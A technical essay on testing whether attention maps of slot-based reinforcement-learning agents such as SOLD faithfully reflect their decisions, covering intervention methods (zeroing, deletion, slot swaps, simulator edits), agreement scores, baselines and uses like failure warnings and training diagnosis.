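$$\text{IoU}(p,q)=\frac{\sum_n p_nq_n}{\sum_n(p_n+q_n-p_nq_n)}$$

If two slots share every location of a cube equally, they score 1/3, the highest possible value because their weights can't sum to more than one. Two slots that cover its left and right halves score zero, so this measure would not detect a clean division of a robot into its parts.

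Leakage is harder to notice than the other faults because the picture can look perfect. Suppose the blue cube's slot encodes the green cube's position, and the actor gets the position from that slot. The map would show the blue distractor as bright and the green target as dim, so an observer would conclude that the agent had learned the wrong task. Replacing the blue cube's slot would seem to confirm this, since the arm would change course. But moving the green cube itself would redirect the arm, while moving the blue cube would barely affect it.

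## Testing the map by intervention

An intervention test runs the same decision twice, once normally and once with a stated change, and compares the outputs. In the example scene, the test might remove the blue cube's slot and compare the actor's mean sideways movement. In STICA, both runs need the same random sample of the policy network's input. In COMET, the search calls the policy network many times, so changing the network's input only at the root of the search tree leaves the other calls unchanged.

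Possible interventions range from dropping a few attention links to moving a cube on the table. They measure different things, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same map.

### Dropping weak links

The mildest test removes only the links that a map shows as dark. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, on Atari-playing agents without slots. Each agent has four attention heads. Each head spreads a total weight of one over a 27 by 20 grid of image locations, and a recurrent network chooses the action from what the heads collect. After training, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of its head's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and let the agents play with this change in place.

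Averaged over 15 runs, the altered agents reached 88 percent of their usual score in Breakout, 89 percent in Ms. Pacman, 98 percent in Space Invaders and 116 percent in Seaquest. The statistical uncertainty was 11 to 13 percentage points for the first three games and 29 for Seaquest. No game shows a clear loss, but a real loss of 10 percent in Breakout or Ms. Pacman would fit the results equally well.

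The similar score after cutting the weak links supports only the claim that those links were unnecessary for scoring well. The test left the strong links alone, so it can't show that they mattered or that the brightest mattered most. The agent could also have reached a similar score through different actions. Convolutional and recurrent layers mix features from neighbouring locations before the heads attend to them, so cutting the link to a dark location doesn't remove all the agent's information about what is there.

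The threshold would need adjusting for slots. In the first example of attention weights, the arm and the green cube had 0.36 each, the goal marker 0.13 and the other three slots 0.05 each. A threshold of a tenth of the maximum, 0.036, would remove nothing, so the map would pass automatically. A fifth of the maximum would remove all three dark slots, which together hold about 15 percent of the weight. Testers should report the total weight removed, especially for a grid of 540 locations, where hundreds of weights too small to see on the map can add up to a large share.

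### Cutting out one slot

A tester can check one slot's effect by cutting its links to the output token in every head and layer. Two common ways to do this are zeroing, which sets the slot's value vector to zero and keeps all the attention weights, and deletion, which removes the slot before the softmax so the remaining weights grow to sum to one.

In the earlier one-head example, the blue cube had a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.01, the green cube 0.2 and 1.0, and the arm 0.1 and 0.5. The head's output was 0.257. Zeroing the blue cube's value changes the output to 0.25. Deleting the blue cube's slot raises the green cube's weight to 0.667 and the arm's to 0.333, and the output rises to 0.833. This increase comes almost entirely from the other two slots' weights more than tripling, rather than from losing the blue cube's content.

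For a slot with weight $w$ and value $v$ in a head with output $o$, the two changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}}=-wv,\qquad \Delta_{\text{delete}}=\frac{w}{1-w}\,(o-v).$$

Zeroing measures how far the slot's value is from zero, and deletion measures how far that value is from the head's output. The factor $w/(1-w)$ also makes deletion very sensitive to large weights.

| Slot | Attention weight | Change after zeroing | Change after deletion |
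|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 0.7 | −0.007 | +0.576 |
| Green cube | 0.2 | −0.200 | −0.186 |
| Arm | 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.027 |

The attention map ranks the three slots perfectly when importance is measured by deletion, but it puts the least important slot first when importance is measured by zeroing. Someone could therefore make the map pass or fail by choosing the intervention, without making an error in either calculation. A claim such as "the movement depends mostly on the blue cube" is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights in their text classifiers, as Mott and colleagues did in their Atari agents, so both sets of results concern deletion.

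Neither method quite matches the ordinary meaning of "if the blue cube weren't there". A value of zero isn't necessarily neutral, because in a head that encodes sideways position it could mean "straight ahead". Deletion gives the actor one slot fewer than it has ever received, since SOLD always supplies the same number and leaves spare slots empty. The most natural test is probably to replace the blue cube's slot with a real empty slot, taken from a scene with fewer cubes. An empty slot still receives some attention. If its value in this head is zero, the output is 0.25 when its attention score equals the blue cube's and 0.625 when it equals the arm's.

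A slot can still affect the output token indirectly after its direct links to that token are cut. In the odd-one-out example, the blue cubes' colours reached the output token through the green cube's slot. Cutting the blue cubes' direct links in the last layer would change little, but cutting their links to the green cube's slot in the first layer could change which cube the arm pushes. If removing a slot entirely has a much larger effect than cutting its direct links, other slots or register tokens are probably relaying its information.

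### Swapping in a slot from another episode

A tester can also replace a slot with one from a different episode. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a similar pair of operations, erasing and replacing, on the internal states of models that explain their own answers, not on agents. Erasing removes the part of a state that lies along a chosen direction. Replacing sets that part to its value when the model processes the same item with a different cue. If the explanation depends on the cue, erasing should move it away from the original reading, and replacing should move it towards the reading that fits the new cue.

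That second prediction is more demanding. Suppose the goal marker is on the left, and a tester inserts a marker slot from an episode where the marker was on the right. An actor that takes the goal's position from this slot should push towards the right. If the arm merely stops or jerks upwards, the slot affects the action, but the result doesn't support the claim that the actor takes the goal's position from it.

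Replacing a slot changes both the content that attention collects and the attention weights. In the one-head example, a tester could replace the blue cube's slot with one whose value is 0.02 and which attracts half as much attention relative to the other slots. The output rises from 0.257 to 0.264 if the tester freezes the old weights, and to 0.395 if the head recalculates them. The difference between the two outputs is the part of the effect that comes from attention moving to the other slots.

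The new slot also has to fit the scene. The new blue cube might occupy the same place as the arm. SOLD's actor takes a whole history as input, so replacing the cube's slot in only the latest frame makes the cube seem to jump. Replacing its slots throughout the history with a matching sequence avoids this. If the leakage tests have shown that the blue cube's slot also carries the green cube's position, the swap changes the information about both cubes.

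*Prism* (2026) applied replacement to a board-game agent that has no slots but assigns each position to a learned concept before choosing a move. In each of 500 positions, *Prism* replaced the assigned concept with five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 interventions. In the median position it changed 80 percent of the time, but in some positions it hardly ever changed, so an average over positions can hide large differences. An attention map might likewise be a good guide to the agent's decisions at some steps of a push but not at others.

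*Prism* also compared how often each concept occurred with how much it mattered. Replacing the agent's move with a random legal one whenever the most frequent concept was active reduced performance by 9.4 percent. Doing the same for a concept that occurred less than half as often reduced it by 48.2 percent. Frequency, like attention weight, was a poor guide to importance here. But a random move does more damage in critical positions, whatever the agent bases its choice on, so this experiment is weaker evidence about the concepts than the paper's first.

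### Permuting the weights

Permutation leaves the slots unchanged and reassigns the output token's weights among them, as Jain and Wallace did with words. In the one-head example, the six possible arrangements of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give outputs from 0.207 to 0.801, so the output depends a good deal on which slot gets which weight. If all three slots had the same value, every arrangement would give the same output, and the pattern in the map would explain nothing about it.

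Shuffling the attention weights tests the pattern as a whole, so it can't identify which slot is important. It is also open to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the trained network would never have produced the shuffled weights. In SOLD, it makes sense to shuffle only among the slots of one frame. Shuffling across frames would also undo the recency bias, so the tester couldn't separate the effect of attending to the wrong objects from the effect of attending to the wrong times.

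A complementary experiment changes how strongly the network depends on an object and checks whether attention changes too. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0.5, a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and has no slots. The method, also called STAR, works without changing the trained weights. In the later layers, it replaces each layer's update to the hidden state with a running average of that update and those of the layers before it, so information from earlier layers persists longer.

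To measure dependence on the object that the robot should handle, they painted over its pixels with the image's average colour and compared the hidden states before and after:

$$\text{object awareness}=\frac{\lVert h-h_{\text{masked}}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

At layer 18, STAR raised this score from 0.056 to 0.087, a 55 percent increase. The attention maps looked almost the same with and without STAR, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to the original in every layer. Zhao and colleagues show this closeness in graphs but don't quantify it.

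They also painted over two control areas of similar size, a set of scattered pixels and a rectangle of background. Painting over the object had 1.81 times the effect of the stronger control in the original policy and 1.98 times with STAR. These ratios imply that sensitivity to the controls also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from greater sensitivity to any damage to the image, and a smaller part is specific to the object.

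The gradient of the chosen action gives some further support, since a larger share of it fell on the object's pixels in all five groups of test tasks. Average success rose modestly, from 48.2 to 50.1 percent, because one group improved from 6.8 to 18.8 percent. Three others declined slightly.

The experiment is reasonably good evidence that a policy's dependence on an object can change without a visible change in its attention map. However, STAR acts on the hidden states and not directly on the attention weights, which makes this outcome more likely than it would be for changes that arise during training. The results don't show how often two ordinarily trained actors with similar maps differ in what they depend on.

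### Changing the object in the simulator

All the tests so far act inside the network. The most direct way to test a claim about an object is to move or recolour it in the simulator, encode the new images and run the actor on the resulting slots. This captures every route from the object to the action, including leakage into other slots, but it can't show which route mattered. Adding a slot swap can help narrow down the route. If moving the green cube redirects the arm, but swapping the cube's slot for one that encodes the new position doesn't, the actor must be getting the position from somewhere else.

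Mott and colleagues tried a simple intervention in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine. They added the image of a fish at the left edge of the screen at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish survived because it existed only in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent can respond to an object it attends to in a new situation, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of having a fish in the image.

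They also blurred one spot of an image at a time and mapped how much the policy and the value estimate changed. In Ms. Pacman, the spots that affected the policy most matched the area one head attended to, and those that affected the value most matched the paths another head scanned. This comparison comes closest to testing whether bright areas of the map matter more, but they made it by eye and reported no measure of agreement.

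The most systematic work of this kind is by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first surveyed 11 papers that used saliency maps, a broad category of heat maps that includes attention maps, and found 46 claims about agents that rested on them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Nine claims were based on attention, and none of them had such evidence.

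They then tested three claims of their own on agents that play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game with enemies. They rewrote each claim to name the salient object, what the agent had supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. They used a version of the games with adjustable settings to change the game state itself, so the altered images were still valid scenes. The agents had neither slots nor attention, and the maps came from gradients, blurring the image and masking objects.

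A common claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, based on saliency maps that highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel's saliency weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended partly on the tunnel's position. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but the experiment didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, and an agent could aim at tunnels even if their saliency varied with position.

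In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed number to zero at intervals, set it to random values at intervals, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000, and recorded 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps for each change. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died sooner, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant in only one case. The agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map was almost no help in predicting when changing the score would reduce the agent's reward.

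The remaining claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid those nearby. People had seen this pattern in the videos, but the measurements didn't confirm it. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

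These experiments are a good model for testing SOLD, but they don't show that its maps are wrong, because Atrey and colleagues didn't test decision attention. Their most useful warning for a slot-based agent is about what they call "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than intended. For example, moving the yellow cube five centimetres might also uncover the goal marker. The arm could then change course because of the marker, and the tester would wrongly attribute the change to the cube.

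### Inputs unlike those in training

A large effect may only show that the actor behaves strangely on unusual inputs, which is the concern behind the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues. Filling a slot with zeros carries this risk because the encoder may never produce such a slot. A borrowed slot is safer by itself, but the combination of slots can still be impossible.

*Causal-JEPA* (2026) shows one way to reduce the problem. Its world model over slots trains with some of the objects' slots masked, so masked slots are among the inputs it was trained on. An actor could train in the same way, but it would be a different actor from the one whose published map is in question.

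The size of an edit matters too. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports attempts to steer an agent without slots onto a longer route through a grid by adding a vector to its internal state at particular squares. Weak edits didn't change the agent's plan. Very strong edits also failed, which the paper attributes to their producing internal states unlike any the agent normally has. Editing more squares made steering more successful when the edits were weak but less successful when they were strong. A test at a single strength could therefore miss a real dependence. Replacing a whole slot avoids the need to choose a strength, because the new vector comes from a real scene at its natural size.

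To help detect the problem, the tester can run a control that changes the slot by the same distance as the swap but in a random direction. If the random change moves the arm as much as the swap does, the swap is poor evidence that the actor uses the object's position. If the random change has little effect, the swap result is easier to trust, though an unusual combination of slots could still be responsible for it.

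### Redundant slots

A tester who changes one slot at a time can miss redundant slots, because the actor can use either one in place of the other. For slots $A$ and $B$, the tester should therefore also measure the effect of changing both, and compare it with the sum of the separate effects:

$$I_{AB}=\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B.$$

If each change alone shifts the movement by 0.01 and the two together shift it by 0.40, then $I_{AB}$ is 0.38, and single-slot tests miss nearly all of the dependence. But a large value doesn't always mean redundancy, because the positions of the cube and the marker also interact.

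Published evidence suggests that useful information is sometimes split between two slots. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) trained policies to imitate demonstrations from single slots. The policies succeeded only with the slots from which a simple predictor could best recover the actions. One slot dominated when each image had up to eight slots, but two did when there were more, and a policy that received both worked better than one that received either alone.

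The paper interprets this as the two slots holding complementary information rather than copies of the same information. Either way, changing one slot at a time would not show their full effect. But each policy in the experiment learned from scratch on the slots it received, so the results show which slots contain useful information, not which ones an existing actor uses.

Testing every pair of slots is easy for a single frame, where eight slots form 28 pairs and even all 256 subsets are few enough to run. Testing every pair across SOLD's history is harder, because the 176 slot tokens at step 21 of a Push episode form 15,400 pairs. It is more sensible to group the tokens by object, change each object's slots in all frames together, and test pairs of objects. Once the tester finds that an object matters, they can search its history for the frames that matter.

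### One step and a whole episode

Editing a slot can change one movement without changing the outcome. If the edit makes the arm move a centimetre too far left, the next camera image shows the error and the actor may correct it. But a tiny change in movement just before contact can send the cube past the marker. An intervention report should therefore state the effect on the immediate action separately from the effect on success or total reward. The attention map should be compared with the effect on the immediate action, since it describes a single decision.

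How long the edit lasts also matters. If the tester changes the actor's input at only one step, the next step begins with normal slots. If the tester changes the encoder's own slot, SAVi starts the next frame from that slot, so the edit may persist. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, because such agents can memorise. The same caution applies to SOLD, because each step of a continued edit adds another altered frame to the actor's history.

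In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long the effect of an edit lasts in world models without slots. They let a model predict several steps ahead and then, for one step, replaced part of its internal state with the state computed from the real observation. The model then continued predicting on its own. They compared this run with a second one that used the same actions and random noise but had no edit.

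When the world model STORM predicted terrain in the game CoinRun, for example, the edit raised the accuracy of its current prediction from 72.2 to 96.4 percent, a gain of 24.2 percentage points. Eight steps later, the gain was 8.7 points, with accuracy at 70.0 percent with the edit and 61.3 percent without it. Across three world models and three tasks, the average gain over the next eight steps was smaller than the immediate gain in six of the nine combinations and larger in the other three. The immediate effect of an edit therefore does not reliably predict even whether the later effect will be smaller or larger.

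Yao and colleagues then restored one part of the later state at a time to its unedited value to find what carried the edits forward. In DIAMOND, which generates images directly, most of the effect passed through the newest generated frame. In DreamerV3, it passed through the recurrent memory. In STORM, a transformer, both the current state and the stored history carried it. SOLD's world model is also a transformer that reads a history, so an edit to a slot could plausibly persist in its predictions through both the current slots and the history. Restoring the current slots while leaving the edited history in place would help separate the two effects.

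Memory matters most for hidden objects, such as the goal sphere in SOLD's main Push map. Removing the sphere's current slot might change nothing, but that wouldn't show that the actor ignores the goal. Testing whether the goal matters at all would require changing its position consistently in every frame of the history. To test whether the actor retrieves that position from the frame where the sphere was last visible, the tester would change that frame alone and compare the effect with that of the same change in neighbouring frames.

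### Tests on slot-based agents

No one appears to have published a test that changes a slot, an attention link or an object and compares the effects with a slot-based agent's map of decision attention. Such a study may exist, but the main papers on these agents rely on other evidence. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) visualised the attention of early slot-based agents in Crafter and judged their policies interpretable because the patterns matched the researchers' intuitions about the game. Mosbach and colleagues support SOLD's map in much the same way.

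Nishimoto and Matsubara compare STICA with versions that lack one or more components. Each version was trained separately and could have learned a different strategy, so the comparison shows which components help learning but not which slots a trained STICA agent depends on. Vakhitov and colleagues show COMET's relevance scores next to its slots and report success rates, but they don't report removing individual slots.

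In the closest experiment, Ewertz removed distractors during an odd-one-out task. This changed real objects and produced physically possible scenes. To test the map, Ewertz could have measured the actor's attention to the removed cubes' first-frame slots, then replaced those slots to see whether the arm chose a different target.

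## Scoring the result and deciding what the map can be used for

After changing each slot in turn, a tester has an attention weight and a measured change in the action for each slot. An agreement score summarizes how well the two match across slots. The score means little until the tester knows how high it would be by chance, or for a rule that ignores the network. How high it needs to be depends on what the map will be used for.

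### Two states, worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one state, the arm is pushing a cube towards a goal, and in another, the agent has to find the odd one out among four objects. The tester replaces each slot with one from another episode and records how far the actor's mean movement shifts.

| Push: slot | Weight | Change | Odd one out: slot | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
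| Robot | 0.40 | 0.32 | Robot | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Cube | 0.30 | 0.41 | Odd object | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Goal | 0.15 | 0.20 | Distractor 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Distractor | 0.10 | 0.02 | Distractor 2 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Background | 0.05 | 0.00 | Distractor 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a slot's two ranks and there are $n$ slots without ties, it is

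$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In the push, the robot and the cube have swapped places and everything else matches, so $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$.

A score of 0.9 on five slots is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 120 ways to order five slots, five score at least that high, namely the perfect order and the four that swap two neighbours, so a random order would do this well about 4 percent of the time. If someone tried ten states and published the best one, random orders would reach 0.9 at least once 35 percent of the time.

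In the odd-one-out state, $\rho$ is still fairly high, at 0.78 when tied slots share their average rank, and the two brightest slots have the largest effects. But the distractors get 20 percent of the weight and account for 45 percent of the summed change, while the robot gets 45 percent of the weight and accounts for only 18 percent of the change. A map like this could support a claim about which two slots matter most, but not about how much the distractors matter.

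Rank correlation misses this because it discards the sizes of the effects. It is also unstable when several effects are nearly equal. Noise that changed the distractors' effects to 0.251, 0.250 and 0.249 would raise $\rho$ to 0.9, while the same three numbers in reverse order would lower it to 0.5. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's $r$ instead, which measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Pearson's $r$ is 0.88 for the push and 0.57 for the odd-one-out state, and noise of this size barely affects it. However, adding the same amount to every slot's effect leaves $r$ unchanged, so the shares are worth reporting as well.

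Researchers have often scored attention against other explanation methods instead of measured changes. *Order in the Court* (2021) traces this practice to Jain and Wallace. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues against it because the other methods hardly agreed with one another on a transformer, so we can learn little about attention from its disagreement with them. Scoring against measured changes avoids this objection, though the result still depends on the intervention.

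### Effects of several slots together

A single swap in the odd-one-out state can produce an invalid scene. Recolouring one distractor to match the odd object leaves two objects of each colour, so there is no odd one out, and the actor has probably never encountered such a scene. Recolouring two distractors produces a valid scene, with the third as the new target, but changes two slots at once.

A deletion curve is a common way to test several slots together. The tester removes slots one at a time, starting with the most attended, and plots the output after each removal. A good ordering changes the output early. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares the curve with one for a random order. If we assume for simplicity that the effects in the table add up, the total change in the push after each removal is 0.32, 0.73, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.95, an average of 0.78. The best possible order averages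 0.79 and a random one 0.57, so attention achieves 92 percent of the possible improvement over random. In the odd-one-out state it achieves 60 percent. Like rank correlation, the curve uses only the order of the weights, so it can't show that the distractors have too little weight.

The curve also depends on what replaces the removed content. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier and found that their ranking varied greatly with the replacement. It also proved that the replacement affects the ranking even in a linear model. If the output is $\sum_i w_ix_i+b$, setting $x_i$ to zero changes it by $w_ix_i$, so the test favours methods that rank inputs by that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the test favours methods that rank inputs by $w_i$ alone.

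Insertion curves, which start from a blank input and add the most important parts first, gave a more stable ranking, but 80 percent of their score came from images very unlike real ones. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and repeats the evaluation with two kinds of replacement. Someone testing SOLD could do the same, using empty slots as one replacement and borrowed slots as the other.

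Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the slots. If $\Delta(C)$ is the effect of a set of slots $C$, and $B_i$ is the set of slots that come before slot $i$ in a random order, the slot's value is its average additional effect over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(B_i\cup\{i\})-\Delta(B_i)\right].$$

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a bill together, but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The number of seats is a poor guide to influence here, as attention weight can be.

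In the redundant pair described earlier, changing either slot alone had an effect of 0.01 and changing both had an effect of 0.40, so each slot gets a value of 0.20. Two independent slots with effects of 0.20 each would get the same values, so it makes sense to report the separate and joint effects too. Five slots require only 32 combinations, but a long history requires grouping slots or sampling the orders.

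Beechey and colleagues also distinguish three things that earlier work often confused: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and the agent's prediction of the outcome. In SOLD, these are the actor's movement, the reward the episode brings, and the critic's estimate of that reward. Each needs its own Shapley values, and an attention map of the actor should be scored only against the Shapley values for the movement.

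### Baselines and sampling

A simple baseline always ranks the robot first, the target second, the goal third and everything else last. In the push, if the distractor is placed ahead of the background, this baseline gives the same order as attention and the same score of 0.9. In the odd-one-out state, a fixed ranking with the robot first, the odd object second and the distractors tied scores 0.88, compared with 0.78 for attention. So in these two states, the attention weights rank the slots no better than a fixed ranking based only on the task description.

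Other baselines are nearly as cheap:

- **Mask size.** Replacing a large object may change the action more simply because it changes more of the scene.
- **Distance to the gripper.** Nearby objects often constrain the next movement most.
- **Gradients.** These measure how sensitive the action is to a small change in each slot.
- **Value-weighted attention.** This is the length-based correction that Kobayashi and colleagues applied to BERT.

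If gradients predict the measured changes better than attention does, the tester should draw the gradients instead. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also describes a common check of adding random noise to a network's layers and seeing how much the explanation changes. This check would be useful for SOLD because SOLD's recency bias would darken old frames even in an actor that had learned nothing.

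The tester should choose the states before looking at their maps and include every phase of the task. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 500 frames from five episodes are closer to five observations than to 500. Long histories can also make weak agreement statistically significant. Jain and Wallace note that the significance of their correlations depended largely on the length of the text. Over the 176 slot tokens at step 21 of a Push episode, a correlation of only 0.15 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level if the tokens were independent, which they aren't. The tester should also repeat the comparison on several agents trained from different random seeds, since each may have learned a different strategy.

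Some evidence compares attention with a score learned from interventions, though it doesn't come from slot-based agents. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, blurred small regions of the images given to the robot policy π0.5 and measured how much its action error grew. They then trained a small network to predict which regions mattered. On frames where people had marked the task-relevant regions, the network scored 40.3 percent for agreement with the marks, and the policy's own attention scored 16.3 percent. These scores measure plausibility because people chose the marks, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how well attention matched the measured effects. Training the policy's attention to follow the network's predictions raised attention's score to 35.7 percent, and average success on four precise assembly tasks rose from 77.0 to 91.5 percent.

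### Matching the evidence to the use

| Use | What the map has to do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hypotheses | Suggest something worth testing | A correctly drawn map and a rough check of the slots |
| Warning of failure | Differ between episodes that will fail and episodes that will succeed | Detection and false-alarm rates on new episodes, compared with simpler signals |
| Diagnosing training | Change when the agent comes to depend on something else | The same frames throughout, several seeds and a behavioural test of the suspected fault |
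| Assurance that an agent ignores an object | At most, suggest which objects to test | Interventions on the object, alone and with others, in many states |
| Helping people judge an agent | Improve their predictions of what it will do | A comparison with people who see no map |

Using the map to find hypotheses requires the least evidence, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the experiment that refutes it. Atrey and colleagues recommend this use for saliency maps, which they call exploratory rather than explanatory tools. SOLD's bright goal sphere, for example, suggests a specific test of the actor's memory. Nishimoto and Matsubara report that STICA's value network attends only to the objects that yield reward, such as a green button. If so, changing other objects may leave the value estimate unchanged, which is easy to check. The main risk is missing a hypothesis because the map is dark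 over an object that matters, as with the distractors in an odd-one-out task.

### Warning of failure

A warning signal needs to predict failure, but it doesn't have to be a faithful explanation. If a robot's attention wanders whenever the robot is about to fail, the wandering is a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the failure.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built such a monitor for four robot policies that follow written instructions and have no slots. The monitor weights attention over image patches by gradients, to emphasise what affects the action, and sums it over each object's mask. It then groups the totals into four roles: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper. Because the roles are the same in every task, the monitor can compare an episode with a successful one, stretching time where one runs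 faster than the other. It stops the robot if the difference stays too large for three seconds.

The test used ten simulated kitchen tasks and 130 rewordings of their instructions, with 20 seconds per episode. Darwish and colleagues set the threshold using only successful episodes, aiming to stop about 5 percent of them by mistake. They applied the same stopping rule to simpler signals, and the last two columns show the share of failures that two of those signals caught.

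| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median stop | Movements only | Attention on named objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s | 72% | 51% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s | 80% | 53% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s | 100% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s | 100% | 82% |

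These are good results, but the movement signal alone, which uses no attention, caught about 96 of the 118 failures, compared with 106 for the full monitor. Nearly all of the difference comes from OpenVLA. The share of attention on the named objects, which is closest to what people read off an attention map, did much worse than either. In most of the failures that the full monitor did not catch, the policy attended to the correct object and then physically missed it.

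The value of a warning also depends on how often the robot fails. At OpenVLA's rates, if one episode in ten failed, about a third of stops would interrupt an episode that would have succeeded. Darwish and colleagues worked out the stopping times from recorded episodes, so the test doesn't show what would happen after a stop.

Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, used a simpler signal for a navigating robot. They picked three of the model's 1,024 attention heads and raised an alarm when their attention suddenly became more spread out. This detected 44.6 percent of departures from the path, with a false-positive rate of 11.7 percent. The choice of heads matters because averaging over all of them might well have hidden the signal.

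Measured dependence can also serve as a warning that an agent may generalise poorly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, masked image regions to estimate their influence on a robot policy's actions, and found that the share of influence from irrelevant features predicted how well the policy generalised. In a slot-based agent, the equivalent would be the distractors' share of the measured change. But someone first has to decide which features are irrelevant. In the invented odd-one-out state, counting the distractors as irrelevant would mark 45 percent of the dependence as a fault, although the agent can't solve the task without comparing them.

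### Diagnosing training

Comparing maps during training can show when an agent starts to depend on something it shouldn't. The most thorough work on this is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025). It uses "attention" to mean relevance rather than attention weights, and its game-playing agents are convolutional networks without attention layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs according to their contributions. Beylier and colleagues add up the scores over each object's pixels and average these totals over 50 inputs, which stay the same throughout training.

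Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60 percent of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20 percent in those trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others were unaffected. Changing the colour of the score and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any agent. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so its score did not reveal this weakness.

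They also built a version of Pong with an extra ball that brought no reward. Agents trained on it still gave this ball some relevance. When tested in situations where they could reach only one of the two balls, they usually chose the rewarding one but sometimes went for the extra one. Agents trained with a reward for hitting the extra ball preferred it. Across these groups, agents more often played the ball to which they gave more relevance.

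Both experiments pair a difference between maps with a change in the game, which makes them much stronger evidence than maps alone. A third experiment is less convincing. Simulated arms trained to press buttons in fixed positions relied mostly on joint position, while arms trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more relevance. Beylier and colleagues see this as a sign that the original agents had overfitted to the fixed positions. However, the agents trained with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the others, so they had hardly learned the task.

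The results also show why comparisons between agents are safer than the numbers in a single map. Three other saliency methods reproduced the main differences between agents, although in Pong they placed more than 60 percent of the relevance on the background. The numbers also depend on how relevance is combined across an object's pixels. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), an earlier version of the work, averaged it, whereas the later version sums it, which favours large objects such as a wall of bricks. This bias is the same for every agent, so it largely cancels out when comparing agents on the same frames.

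The same approach should suit decision attention in a slot-based agent. But SOLD's encoder keeps changing during training, so the same frame produces different slots at different times. The tester would have to match slots to objects again at each checkpoint, and a shift in an object's attention weight could come from a change in the encoder.

### Showing that an agent ignores an object

Low attention to a slot is poor evidence that the agent ignores the object in it. The Amidar agents that Atrey and colleagues tested lost reward when the displayed score was changed, even though the score's saliency hardly changed. To be sure that an agent ignores an object, a researcher has to change the object itself in every way that could matter, including its colour in an odd-one-out task.

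A tester can put an upper limit on the remaining risk. Suppose the tester changes the yellow cube in 300 independently sampled scenes, and the action never shifts by more than the tolerance. With 95 percent confidence, larger shifts then occur in fewer than about 1 percent of such scenes. This limit applies only to the network tested, and doesn't cover other kinds of scenes or simultaneous changes to another object. Relying on the map to reveal later changes to that network would be unsafe, since the attention maps of a robot policy looked much the same after Zhao and colleagues altered its hidden states.

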